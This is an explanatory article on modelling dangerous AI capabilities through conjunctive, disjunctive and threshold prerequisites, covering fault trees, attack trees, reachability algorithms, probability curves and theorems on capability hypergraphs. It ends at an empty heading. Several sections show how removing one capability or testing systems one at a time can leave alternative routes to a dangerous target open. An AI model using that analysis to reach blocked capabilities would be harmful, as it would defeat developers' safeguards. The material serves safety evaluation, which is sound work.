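# Conjunctive, disjunctive and threshold prerequisites in models of dangerous AI capability

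## What is a capability model, and how can one capability depend on others?

A capability model describes the simpler abilities, called prerequisites, that an AI system or group of AI systems must have before it can achieve a more complex target. Developers and outside evaluators use such models mostly for dangerous targets, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. An evaluator who knows which prerequisites a system has can work out whether it can achieve the target.

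What test results imply about a system depends heavily on how the capability model combines the prerequisites. Suppose the model lists four prerequisites and tests find three of them in a system. If the target capability requires all four, the system falls short. If it requires any one of the four, or any three, the system can already reach it. A developer who specifies the wrong rule can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the same test results.

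### Why test the parts?

The most direct way to learn whether an AI system can do something dangerous is to let it try, but doing so is often irresponsible. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an amateur who builds a bioweapon with a model's help. Evaluators can't run that experiment, but they can check whether the model helps a person pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. They call such substitutes proxy tasks. A full trial may also cost too much. NIST, the US standards institute, adds in its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that evaluators may lack the time, infrastructure and niche expertise of a real attacker, so even an expensive imitation could fail to show what an attacker could do.

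Testing the parts also gives developers more time, because a system may acquire several of them well before it can do the whole. Researchers call a part that serves as an early sign a precursory capability. Developers can also leave what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls a safety buffer. They pick a test result that indicates the model is still some distance from the dangerous level, measured in computing power or months, and use that gap to prepare safeguards. NIST would have developers start before training by writing down, for each threat, the likely actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, and how much a model's capabilities matter to each task. Automated tests that need few resources come first, and more resource-intensive tests follow if the results are inconclusive or worrying. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies a similar breakdown to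 offensive cyber capabilities, going from one main claim to several risk models and from those to proxy tasks.

Assessing a dangerous capability by testing its parts works only if the assessor knows how the parts relate to the whole. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, separates "bottleneck assessments", which test the capabilities that experts consider most relevant, from "threat simulation assessments", which imitate a scenario. Calling a capability a bottleneck assumes that an attacker cannot get round its absence. If the attacker can hire someone or buy a tool instead, a low score on that capability is not reassuring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that several moderate abilities may support effective action once a workflow combines them, so an assessment has to cover their interaction as well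 as each ability alone.

### Capabilities, profiles and prerequisites

A capability is the ability to do a stated kind of task. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses the word for anything from speech recognition to database queries, and includes abilities supplied by a software tool or a process with human help. This breadth is useful because evaluators often test a model that comes with tools, or several models that work together. A capability profile is the set of capabilities that such a system or group has. A profile either includes a capability or doesn't, but real abilities come in degrees, so an evaluator first has to set a pass mark (say, writing working programs of a given size nine times out of ten). A different pass mark can give the same system a different profile.

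A prerequisite is a capability that a capability model lists as a condition for another one. The word covers two relations that logicians distinguish. A capability is necessary for a target if no system can reach the target without it. A set of capabilities is sufficient if every system that has the whole set can reach the target. For example, a taxi is sufficient for getting to the station but not necessary, since a bus will do. A valid ticket is necessary for the train journey, but it isn't sufficient because the passenger also has to get to the platform.

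"Sufficient" here refers only to abilities. Causing harm often also requires physical infrastructure and means of distribution, as NIST points out, and AI may help with only some of the tasks involved. A capability model describes what a system could do given the opportunity, but not whether it will get that opportunity or use it.

A model is monotone if gaining a capability never makes another one unreachable. Spera's model is monotone, as is any model that contains only "all of these", "any of these" and "at least k of these" rules. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a NASA manual on diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes, describes a rule that is not monotone, the exclusive-OR gate. Its output occurs if exactly one of its inputs occurs, so a second input switches it off. If training adds one skill to an AI system and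 damages another, the rules can still be monotone, because the profile itself has lost something.

### All of these, any of these, at least k of these

Let T be the target and A₁ to Aₙ its listed prerequisites. Let xᵢ be 1 if the profile contains Aᵢ and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

In a conjunctive dependency the target needs all of the listed prerequisites:

T = A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ, or equivalently x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = n

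Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, an article on computer security, gives the example of a locked safe. A thief who wants to learn the combination by eavesdropping must both overhear the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

In a disjunctive dependency the target needs any one of the listed prerequisites:

T = A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ … ∨ Aₙ, or equivalently x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ 1

The same thief can open the safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or having installed it badly. He needs only one of these methods.

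In a threshold dependency the target needs at least k of the n listed prerequisites:

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ k

A bank vault that opens with any two of three managers' keys is an example of a threshold rule. For keys A, B and C, the rule is (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C). Stamatelatos and colleagues draw a system that fails when two of its three parallel units fail, first in this long form and then with a single "combination gate" marked 2. They recommend the gate partly because an analyst who writes out every combination may get one wrong.

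A threshold rule requires at least k of n prerequisites, so it is conjunctive when k = n and disjunctive when k = 1. It treats the prerequisites as interchangeable, but many rules do not. For example, "A, and either B or C" requires A but only one of B and C, so it cannot be written as a single conjunction, disjunction or threshold on the three.

The terms "threshold", "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" also have other meanings in discussions of AI risk. Safety policies at AI companies use "capability threshold" to mean a level of ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines it as the level at which access to a model would significantly enhance an actor's ability to cause severe harm. A threshold dependency instead requires a certain number of prerequisites. "Conjunctive" and "disjunctive" can also describe models of the probability of a disaster. According to *Conjunctive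 vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a disaster is at most as probable as each of its conditions in a conjunctive model, and at least as probable as each in a disjunctive one. The page's conjunctive example is Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which has six conditions that must all hold, and its disjunctive example is Nate Soares's view of AI risk. It calls both kinds of model simplifying assumptions, since real disasters can mix the two. Capability dependencies can also mix them, but they describe what a system can do and don't need probabilities.

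### Reachable capabilities, routes and blocking sets

A capability is reachable from a profile if repeatedly applying the model's rules, until nothing new appears, produces it. For example, suppose someone with a driving licence and a credit card can hire a van, and someone with a van and a free weekend can move house. Moving house is then reachable from the profile {licence, card, free weekend} in two rounds, even though the profile doesn't include a van. In Spera's version, the rules form a capability hypergraph, a network whose arrows can each start from several capabilities at once, and the procedure stops after at most as many rounds as there are capabilities.

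Evaluators also need to work backward from the target to the profiles that yield it. A route is a minimal set of capabilities that is enough for the target, meaning that the set is no longer enough if any member is removed. The same target can have one route of two capabilities and another of five. A blocking set is a minimal set of capabilities whose joint absence rules out every route to the target. The shared core consists of the capabilities that appear in every route. These are exactly the capabilities necessary for the target, and each is a blocking set by itself.

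### A running example

The following case is invented, and nobody has measured the dependencies in it. The target T is "completes a long technical project unsupervised". Five capabilities bear on it: planning (P), coding (C), research (R), recruiting human help (H) and using specialist software (S). The rule is:

T = P ∧ [(C ∧ R) ∨ H ∨ (S ∧ R)]

In words, the system must be able to plan, and it must have at least one of three ways to get the technical work done. It can do the research and write the code itself, recruit people to do both, or do the research itself and use specialist software for the coding.

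To find the routes, multiply P into the bracket as in ordinary algebra:

T = (P ∧ C ∧ R) ∨ (P ∧ H) ∨ (P ∧ S ∧ R)

The candidates are {P, C, R}, {P, H} and {P, S, R}. None contains another, so none has a superfluous member and all three are routes. P is the only capability common to all three, so the shared core is {P}.

A blocking set must include at least one member of every route. P is in every route, so {P} is a blocking set. If P stays, breaking the route {P, H} requires removing H. The other two routes, {P, C, R} and {P, S, R}, can be broken by removing either R, which they share, or both C and S. The other minimal blocking sets are therefore {H, R} and {H, C, S}.

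Suppose a developer's tests show convincingly that a system cannot code. This doesn't rule out the dangerous capability, because the system could still have all the abilities in {P, H} or {P, S, R}. The developer would also have to show that the system can neither recruit people nor use the specialist software. Evidence that it cannot plan would rule out the dangerous capability on its own.

Reliability engineers' names for these sets can mislead a newcomer, because "cut" refers to the sets that bring the event about. If we treat the target as the failure under study, a route is what Stamatelatos and colleagues call a minimal cut set, a smallest set of events that together produce the failure. A blocking set corresponds to their minimal path set, a smallest set of events such that the failure cannot happen if none of them occurs.

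### What makes a model conjunctive-only

A conjunctive-only model gives each capability a single list of prerequisites, all of them required. For the project example, such a model might contain only the entry "T needs P, C and R", which describes the first route correctly but omits the other two. Listing all five capabilities out of caution would not fix this, because the model would then wrongly require H and S as well.

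The restriction to one list matters more than the word "and". Take three separate rules:

- P and C and R are enough for T.
- P and H are enough for T.
- P and S and R are enough for T.

A rule that allows alternatives can be rewritten as several lists of prerequisites, each of which requires everything on it. A system needs to satisfy only one of the lists, so together they state the original rule exactly. A model can therefore allow alternatives even if every rule in it is conjunctive. To establish that a model is conjunctive-only, one also has to check whether any capability has more than one list.

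Adding intermediate steps does not remove the restriction. If T needs P and "does the technical work", and "does the technical work" needs C and R, the two lists combine into the single list P, C, R. The model allows alternatives only if some capability in the chain has a second list of prerequisites.

### Where the diagrams come from

Engineers were drawing structures of this kind by the early 1960s, when the US Air Force wanted to know how likely a Minuteman nuclear missile was to launch by accident. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* for the missile programme credits the idea to Bell Telephone Laboratories, whose launch safety study of 15 September 1962 introduced fault trees and equivalent Boolean equations. Boeing's sample tree has an inadvertent launch at the top and three branches beneath it: faults that improperly start the launch sequence, random failures that produce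 the launch events without any such sequence, and combinations of the two. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Fault Tree Handbook*, by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, in January 1981, and the NASA manual of 2002 is its aerospace successor.

The method works backwards from the failure in small steps. At each step the analyst looks for what Stamatelatos and colleagues call "the necessary and sufficient immediate events". If no water comes out of a tap, for example, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. If no water is reaching it, the analyst considers the next valve up the line before anything as distant as a burst main.

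Security researchers applied the same construction to deliberate attacks. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of these methods, credits the first threat tree to Weiss. Schneier's attack trees put the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of achieving it below. They are closer to a capability model than fault trees are, because the event at the root is something an agent accomplishes. Each node is either an AND node or an OR node. The analyst marks the lowest nodes as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of its children are.

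The marks can also be prices. An OR node then has the price of its cheapest child, and an AND node has the sum of its children's prices. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person well enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the price of getting in rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to the next cheapest method (presumably hiring thugs to make threats, Schneier suggests). Whoever draws such a tree may forget an attack, as Schneier concedes, and leaving out a child of an OR node can only make the safe look more secure than it is.

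## How do the three structures differ in what they make reachable?

An analyst can evaluate an attack tree by starting at the lowest nodes and working upwards. A capability model needs a little more bookkeeping, because one capability may be a prerequisite in several rules, and one rule may produce a prerequisite for another. Computer scientists handle this by counting how many of each rule's prerequisites have been met, which works for "all", "any" and "at least k" rules.

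### Computing what is reachable

Give each rule a counter for the number of prerequisites it still needs. If the rule lists n prerequisites, the counter starts at n when the rule requires all of them, at 1 when any one is enough, and at k when it requires at least k. Put the capabilities in the starting profile on a to-do list, then repeat the following steps until the list is empty:

1. Take a capability off the list.
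2. Subtract one from the counter of every rule that has it as a prerequisite.
3. If a counter reaches zero, the rule fires. Add the capability it produces to the list, unless that capability has been on the list before.

Every capability that was ever on the list is reachable, and nothing else is.

Spera uses this procedure for rules that require all their prerequisites. In *Directed Hypergraphs and Applications*, Gallo, Longo and colleagues (1990) count up instead, and fire a rule when the count equals its number of prerequisites. In *Extending the Stable Model Semantics with More Expressive Rules*, Simons adapts the procedure to thresholds for logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from if-then rules. He credits the basic algorithm to Dowling and Gallier. For a rule that needs k of its n prerequisites, his counter starts at n and the rule fires when only n − k are missing,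 which has the same effect as starting at k and firing at zero.

The earlier project example illustrates the differences. It has planning (P), coding (C), research (R), recruiting (H), specialist software (S) and the target T. X stands for "produces working software" and W for "gets the technical work done". A second invented target, Q, stands for "runs a small software business" and adds a threshold to the example.

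| Rule | Produces | Prerequisites | Counter starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | any of C, S | 1 |
| 2 | W | all of X, R | 2 |
| 3 | W | H | 1 |
| 4 | T | all of P, W | 2 |
| 5 | Q | at least three of T, R, S, H | 3 |

Rules 1 to 4 are equivalent to the earlier formula for T. Suppose a system can plan, do research and use specialist software, so its profile is {P, R, S}.

| Capability taken off the list | Counters that change | New capability |
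|---|---|---|
| P | rule 4: 2 → 1 | none |
| R | rule 2: 2 → 1; rule 5: 3 → 2 | none |
| S | rule 1: 1 → 0; rule 5: 2 → 1 | X |
| X | rule 2: 1 → 0 | W |
| W | rule 4: 1 → 0 | T |
| T | rule 5: 1 → 0 | Q |
| Q | none | none |

The system can neither code nor recruit people, but both targets are reachable. T is also one of the three prerequisites that make Q reachable. An evaluator who compared rule 5 with only the starting profile would therefore have found just R and S and concluded that the system was one prerequisite short.

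Taking P, R and S off the list in a different order would give the same result, because applying one rule never disables another. The procedure also handles circular rules. If a job requires experience and experience requires a job, someone who starts with neither gets neither, because both counters stay at 1.

Gallo and colleagues also record which rule first produced each capability, so an analyst can trace a target back to its sources. Here Q came from T, R and S; T came from P and W; W came from X and R; and X came from S. These capabilities all derive from {P, R, S}. The trace shows one route to the target but doesn't list the others.

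The procedure's running time grows in proportion to the size of the model, because each capability goes through the to-do list at most once and each entry in a rule's list of prerequisites requires at most one subtraction. Spera writes the running time as O(n + mk), where n is the number of capabilities, m is the number of rules and k is the length of the longest list of prerequisites (not a threshold here). A model with 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of ten prerequisites each requires at most 50,000 subtractions. Rechecking every rule in full after each new capability could take 50 million checks.

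### Counting routes and blocking sets

If a target has five prerequisites and no intermediate steps, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles, since a system may have or lack each prerequisite.

| | All five | At least three | Any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 1, of five capabilities | 10, of three each | 5, of one each |
| Blocking sets | 5, of one each | 10, of three each | 1, of five capabilities |
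| Shared core | all five | empty | empty |
| Profiles that reach the target | 1 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 31 of 32 |

To judge how easily a system can reach the target, an assessor has to consider how many capabilities each route requires as well as the number of routes. The threshold rule has twice as many routes as the "any" rule, but only about half as many profiles satisfy it because each of its routes requires three capabilities.

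For a rule that needs at least k of n prerequisites, every choice of k prerequisites is a route. The number of ways to choose k things from n is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. For three out of five this is 120 / (6 × 2) = 10. *Reliability Block Diagram*, an appendix on engineering diagrams, draws such a structure as C(n, k) parallel branches, each with k components in a row. The drawing soon becomes unmanageable. "At least 10 of 20" has 184,756 routes, and Simons's single threshold rule replaces that many separate rules.

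The target is blocked when fewer than k of the n prerequisites are present, which means that at least n − k + 1 are absent. Any n − k + 1 prerequisites therefore form a blocking set, and there are C(n, n − k + 1) sets of this size.

To block a target that needs at least k of n capabilities, one must block at least n − k + 1 of them. If a target needs at least two of five, it has ten routes of two capabilities and five blocking sets of four. If it needs at least four of five, it has five routes of four and ten blocking sets of two. The extreme cases are "all", where blocking one capability is enough to block the target, and "any", where having one capability is enough to reach it. With "at least three of five", reaching the target and blocking it both take three capabilities, so the table has the same entry for its routes and its blocking sets.

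### How likely is the target?

An evaluator may not know which prerequisites a system has. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the target is reachable is then:

- all of n: pⁿ
- any of n: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
- at least k of n: the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

The "any" formula subtracts from 1 the chance that every prerequisite is missing. The threshold formula adds up the chances of having exactly k prerequisites, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. For "at least three of five" with p = 0.3, the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.132. Exactly four adds 0.028 and all five adds 0.002, for a total of 0.163 after rounding.

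| Chance of each prerequisite | All five | At least three | Any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.832 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.969 |
| 0.8 | 0.328 | 0.942 | 0.9997 |

Two evaluators can agree completely about the system's parts and still disagree about the probability. At p = 0.3, an evaluator who assumes an "all" rule puts it at about 1 in 400, while one who assumes an "any" rule puts it at more than 4 in 5.

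Independence is a strong assumption, since the three figures get closer when prerequisites tend to occur together. If a system always has either all five or none, each figure equals p.

### Why the whole can seem to arrive suddenly

Reliability engineers studied these formulas to calculate how likely a machine is to work when each of its parts works with probability p. They call a machine that needs all its parts a series system, and one that needs any one of them a parallel system. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed how to build reliable circuits from unreliable relays, which are electrically operated switches. Birnbaum, Esary and Saunders (1961) extended the analysis to the much wider class of systems that are more likely to work when more of their components work. Barlow and Proschan later set out the theory in a textbook.

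Birnbaum and colleagues found that, under mild conditions, the system's probability of working is an S-shaped function of p, the probability that each component works. *The Shape of Node Reliability* (Brown and Mol, 2017) defines an S-shaped curve as one that runs from 0 to 1, always rises, and crosses the diagonal once, from below to above. On the diagonal, the system is exactly as reliable as one of its components, so it is less reliable than a single component before the crossing and more reliable after it.

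Birnbaum and colleagues proved this for systems that fail whenever at most one component works and work whenever at most one component has failed. For capabilities, this means that no single prerequisite is enough and none is indispensable. Every threshold rule with k between 2 and n − 1 meets these conditions, but "all" and "any" rules do not. For p between 0 and 1, the curve of an "all" rule stays below the diagonal and that of an "any" rule stays above it. The project target T has planning as its shared core, so it can never be more probable than planning.

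The threshold curve is S-shaped because one more prerequisite is most likely to make a difference at intermediate values of p. Under "at least three of five", gaining a given prerequisite matters only if exactly two of the other four are already present, which has probability 6p²(1 − p)². This is about 5% at p = 0.1, where the system usually has too few of the others, 37.5% at p = 0.5, and about 5% again at p = 0.9, where it usually has enough already. Under "all", the extra prerequisite matters only if the other four are present, which becomes more likely as p rises, while under "any" it matters only if the other four are absent, which becomes less likely.

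Suppose that p rises by 0.1 a year, from 0.1 to 0.9. In the first year, the probability of reaching the "at least three of five" target rises from 0.009 to 0.058, a gain of about five percentage points. When p goes from 0.4 to 0.5, the probability rises from 0.317 to 0.500, a gain of eighteen points for the same increase in p. Someone who watched only the target would see little movement for two years and then a rapid rise. The rise is steeper when there are more prerequisites. If a target needs at least 60 of 100, its probability rises from about 0.03 to about 0.99 as p goes from 0.5 to 0.7.

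Birnbaum and colleagues use "critical value" for the point where the curve crosses the diagonal. The whole is less probable than any one part below this value and more probable above it. For five prerequisites, the critical value is about 0.13 if the target needs two, 0.5 if it needs three and about 0.87 if it needs four. The same limit applies to a computer design that Lyons analyses and credits to von Neumann, which runs three identical modules and takes a majority vote on their outputs. Assuming the modules' errors are independent and the vote itself never fails, the majority is right 97.2% of the time if each module is right 90% of the time. If each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 21.6% of the time, so the extra modules make the output less reliable.

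Layers of rules make the change sharper still. Birnbaum and colleagues considered replacing every component of a system with a copy of the whole system, and then repeating the replacement. Above the critical value the reliability of the result approaches 1, and below it the reliability approaches 0. In a capability model, this means a target that needs at least three of five intermediate capabilities, each of which needs at least three of five simpler ones. Starting from p = 0.3, the probability falls to 0.163 after one layer, 0.033 after two and 0.0004 after three. Starting from p = 0.7, it rises to 0.837, 0.967 and 0.9996. (These figures assume that no two intermediate capabilities share a prerequisite.)

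These curves show the probability that a system can reach the target, or equivalently the share of many similar systems that can. A single system goes from unable to able in one step. Under "at least three of five", the target is as unreachable with two prerequisites as with none, and the third makes it reachable. Under "all", a system can acquire four of the five and still be unable to reach the target. Past attempts at the target give poor warning under this rule, because every attempt fails until the system acquires the last prerequisite.

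The curves always rise because the model is monotone. Brown and Mol studied networks in which every working node must be able to communicate with every other working node. An additional working node can break this condition if it has no link to the rest. For six nodes in a line, the probability that all working nodes can communicate falls as p increases from about 0.21 to about 0.59.

### When does the target arrive?

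If a system never loses a capability, and the target becomes available as soon as its rule is satisfied, an "all" target arrives with its last prerequisite, an "any" target with its first, and an "at least k" target with its k-th. If five prerequisites arrive in months 2, 5, 9, 14 and 30, the target arrives in month 30 under "all", month 9 under "at least three" and month 2 under "any".

Engineers apply the same rule to breakdowns. *Preservation of some stochastic orders by distortion functions* (2024) defines a k-out-of-n system as one that fails once k of its n components have failed. *Reliability Block Diagram* uses the same phrase for a system that needs k working components. A reader who takes a formula from this literature has to check which meaning applies.

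Forecasters who agree about each prerequisite can still differ widely on when the target capability will arrive. Suppose five prerequisites will each arrive independently at a random time in the next six years, with every moment equally likely. On average, the target arrives after one year if any one prerequisite is enough, after three years if any three are enough, and after five years if all five are required.

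Delaying a prerequisite also has different effects. With arrivals in months 2, 5, 9, 14 and 30, suppose a developer holds back the one that decides the date by twelve months:

- Under "all", the last arrival moves from month 30 to month 42, and the target moves with it.
- Under "at least three", the arrival planned for month 9 moves to month 21. The one in month 14 is now the third, so the target comes only five months later.
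- Under "any", the arrival planned for month 2 moves to month 14, but another prerequisite arrives in month 5, so the delay is three months.

For chains of rules, Gallo and colleagues give a formula that combines the conjunctive and disjunctive cases. Each rule produces its capability once its last prerequisite has arrived and any delay in the rule itself has passed. If several rules can produce the same capability, it arrives at the earliest of their dates. For a threshold rule, which needs any k of its prerequisites, the k-th earliest prerequisite date replaces the latest one.

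In the project example, suppose planning arrives in month 6, specialist software in month 10, research in month 14, coding in month 20 and recruiting in month 30, with no further delays. Working software (X) is available from month 10. The technical work (W) has to wait for research in month 14, and since planning is already available, T arrives in month 14 too. Coding arrives too late to affect any of these dates. If research slipped to month 40, T would arrive in month 30 instead, because the system could then recruit people to do the work.

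### What does removing one capability achieve?

A developer may try to make a dangerous target unreachable by removing a capability, for example by training the system not to use it or by withdrawing a tool. If the system has all five prerequisites, removing any one of them blocks an "all" target. Blocking an "at least three" target takes three removals, and blocking an "any" target takes five. In general, a system that has j of the prerequisites, with j at least k, loses an "at least k" target only after j − k + 1 removals. A system that has exactly three of the five therefore loses an "at least three" target after one removal. Two systems that work together may have more prerequisites between them than either has alone, in which case blocking the target takes more removals.

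If the evaluator doesn't know which prerequisites the system has, the effect of removing one is a change in the target's probability. The table below compares that probability before and after the developer makes one of the five prerequisites permanently unavailable.

| Chance of each prerequisite | All five | At least three | Any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 → 0 | 0.163 → 0.084 | 0.832 → 0.760 |
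| 0.5 | 0.031 → 0 | 0.500 → 0.313 | 0.969 → 0.938 |
| 0.8 | 0.328 → 0 | 0.942 → 0.819 | 0.9997 → 0.998 |

For the threshold target, the removal roughly halves the probability at p = 0.3 but cuts it by only about an eighth at p = 0.8. A safeguard that works well on a weak system can therefore lose much of its value as systems improve, even if it removes the capability just as completely.

A single removal can also block one target and leave another reachable. If the system in the project example starts with the profile {P, C, R, S} and loses specialist software (S), it can still write the code itself, so T remains reachable. Q becomes unreachable, because rule 5 requires three of T, R, S and H, and only T and R are left.

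Removing an intermediate capability may achieve nothing. If a developer deletes "produces working software" (X) from the profile but leaves coding or specialist software in place, rule 1 produces X again. To prevent this, the developer has to remove both coding and specialist software, or find a safeguard that stops rule 1 from working.

### Capabilities that come in degrees

So far a profile has either included a capability or not. The three structures also have natural counterparts when each capability has a score between 0 and 1. Huseby and Dahl (2022), in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, express the state of a series system as the minimum of its components' states and that of a parallel system as the maximum. Similarly, an "all" target has the score of its weakest prerequisite, and an "any" target has the score of its strongest.

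A series system can be written as the minimum of its components' states or as their product, x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ. The two agree when every state is 0 or 1 but can differ for values in between. For example, two scores of 0.5 have a minimum of 0.5 and a product of 0.25. The product suits scores that are independent success rates on steps that must all succeed, while the minimum suits a task whose quality depends on its worst part.

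For thresholds, the usual counterpart is a weighted sum with a cut-off:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ c

Simons includes rules of this form for yes-or-no conditions. If every weight is 1 and the cut-off is k, the rule is an ordinary threshold. Unequal weights can also express rules such as "A, and either B or C", which becomes 2A + B + C ≥ 3 and which no single ordinary threshold on the three conditions can express.

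Suppose a system scores 0.9 on planning, 0.4 on coding and 0.7 on research, and the target requires an overall score of 0.6. If the overall score is the minimum, 0.4, the system fails. If it is the maximum, 0.9, the system passes. The system also passes with a weighted sum, which is 0.67 when the weights are equal and add up to 1, because strong planning makes up for weak coding. An ordinary "at least two of three" rule doesn't allow this compensation. It is exactly equivalent to using the second-highest score, which is 0.7 here, so the system passes. If the coding score improves from 0.4 to 0.5, the minimum rises by 0.1 and the weighted sum by about 0.03, while the maximum and the second-highest score don't change.

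## What has been proved about capability networks, and can conjunctive rules express alternatives and thresholds?

The counting procedure evaluates one profile at a time. An assessor who oversees several systems, or one system that keeps gaining tools, also needs results that hold for every profile. Spera, who works at the company Minerva CQ, published theorems of this kind in March 2026, in the preprint that introduced the capability hypergraph. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), published the same month, restates the definitions and translates the theory into a database query language. The main theorem is correct and easy to check. Some of the others are wrong, including two that fail on a network of three capabilities.

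### Safe and unsafe profiles

An arrow in a capability hypergraph fires when a profile contains all its prerequisites, and it may produce several capabilities at once. Spera writes cl(A), the closure of a starting profile A, for everything reachable from A. The closure always contains A, enlarging A never shrinks the closure, and taking the closure a second time adds nothing.

The assessor then names a set of forbidden capabilities. A profile is safe if its closure contains none of them, and the safe region is the set of all safe profiles. Removing capabilities from a profile never adds anything to its closure, so every subset of a safe profile is also safe. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe profile that becomes safe if it loses any one capability.

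Minimal unsafe sets include the routes, but also some other sets. A forbidden capability is a minimal unsafe set by itself, since a system that already has it needs nothing else. Combinations that include intermediate capabilities can also count. In the project example, where X is "produces working software" and W is "gets the technical work done", forbidding T gives six minimal unsafe sets: the three routes {P, C, R}, {P, H} and {P, S, R}, plus {P, X, R}, {P, W} and {T}. An assessor who wants to know which basic abilities are enough for T has to discard the last three.

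### Two safe systems can be unsafe together

Spera's main theorem is that two safe profiles can form an unsafe one when combined. The proof uses two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden capability f, and one arrow from u₁ and u₂ together to f. A system with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot reach f, but the two systems combined have both prerequisites and can reach it. The same happens in the project example if one system can plan and do research while another can code. Neither can complete the project alone, but together they have every capability in the route {P, C, R}.

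If every arrow has a single prerequisite, this cannot happen. Anything reachable from the combined profile can then be reached by a chain of arrows from one starting capability. At least one of the systems has that capability, so that system could have followed the chain alone. In symbols, cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B). Spera states this equation only for systems whose closures don't overlap, but the argument works without that condition.

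Two safe profiles can be unsafe together if and only if the target has a route of at least two capabilities. Such a route can be split between two systems. By the definition of a route, neither part is enough alone, but the two parts together are. If every route consists of one capability, then an unsafe combined profile contains one of those capabilities, and whichever system has it was already unsafe. Spera's claim that any system with conjunctive rules will show the effect is slightly too strong. Suppose a and b together produce f, but a also produces f alone. Then the only route is {a}, so two safe systems stay safe together.

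Thresholds also produce this effect. Suppose the target needs at least three of five prerequisites and two systems have two each. Neither can reach the target alone. Together they have four prerequisites if their pairs don't overlap and three if they share one, and either is enough. They fall short only if both have the same pair, so nine of the ten pairs the second system might have make the combination unsafe. If the target needed all five prerequisites, the two systems could not reach it even together, and if it needed only one, each could already reach it alone.

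Testing the systems in pairs can miss a dangerous combination of three or more. If the target needs three capabilities and each of three systems has a different one, no pair can reach the target, but all three together can. The assessor has to run the reachability procedure on the combined profile of the whole group.

The theorem treats a group as a single system with all its members' capabilities. Real systems may be unable to divide a task or pass work to each other. A modeller can allow for this by adding "can exchange instructions and files" as a prerequisite of the arrow, but a model without such prerequisites will overstate what groups can do. The proof shows that separate safety tests don't guarantee a safe combination, but not how often real tasks need several capabilities at once, which Spera tried to measure in logs of tool use.

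### Writing alternatives and thresholds as arrows

Several conjunctive rules for one capability can together express alternatives, as the three separate rules for the project did. Spera's proof about computing time uses this to translate a circuit of AND and OR gates into a hypergraph. An AND gate with two inputs becomes one arrow with two prerequisites, and an OR gate with two inputs becomes two arrows with one prerequisite each. A capability hypergraph is therefore limited to conjunctions only if the modeller gives each capability only one arrow.

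Such a network can express any monotone structure if it has one arrow from each of the target's routes to the target. A profile reaches the target exactly when it contains one of these routes, which is also exactly when an arrow fires. The network can't express a non-monotone structure, because gaining a capability never stops an arrow from firing.

The difficulty with writing "at least k of n" this way is that it takes one arrow for each of the C(n, k) routes. If the network contains only the n prerequisites and the target, no version has fewer arrows. When a profile consists of exactly one route, some arrow to the target must fire from it, so all of that arrow's prerequisites lie in the route. The arrow can't leave out any member of the route, because it would then also fire from a profile with fewer than k prerequisites. Each route therefore needs its own arrow.

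A modeller can shorten the list by adding nodes that keep count. For "at least two of A, B and C", let D mean "has A", E mean "has at least one of A and B", and G mean "has both A and B". Six arrows then express the rule:

- A produces D.
- D produces E.
- B produces E.
- D and B together produce G.
- G produces the target.
- E and C together produce the target.

The general method adds a node for "has at least j of the first i prerequisites". A system gains that node if it has either j of the first i − 1 prerequisites, or j − 1 of them and the i-th. The method uses 2k(n − k + 1) − k arrows if we leave out nodes that can't contribute to the target.

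| Rule | Arrows without counting nodes | Arrows with counting nodes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 3 | 3 | 6 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 10 | 15 |
| At least 5 of 10 | 252 | 55 |
| At least 10 of 20 | 184,756 | 210 |

The counting nodes save space, but "has at least nine of the first nineteen prerequisites" is not an ability that anyone could test. Spera makes a related objection to using an "and" node to imitate a joint prerequisite in an ordinary network, where each arrow starts from one capability. He argues that such a node isn't a genuine capability of the system. That standard would exclude the counting nodes too, so a threshold would need all C(n, k) arrows. Adding a threshold rule to the notation, as Simons did for logic programs, avoids both the artificial nodes and the extra arrows.

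Conjunctive arrows can express alternatives and thresholds exactly, provided that the modeller writes all of them, but 184,756 arrows are too many to write by hand. A modeller who has only this notation and suspects a large threshold is likely to write down a few familiar combinations and leave out the other routes.

### Which rules do not fit?

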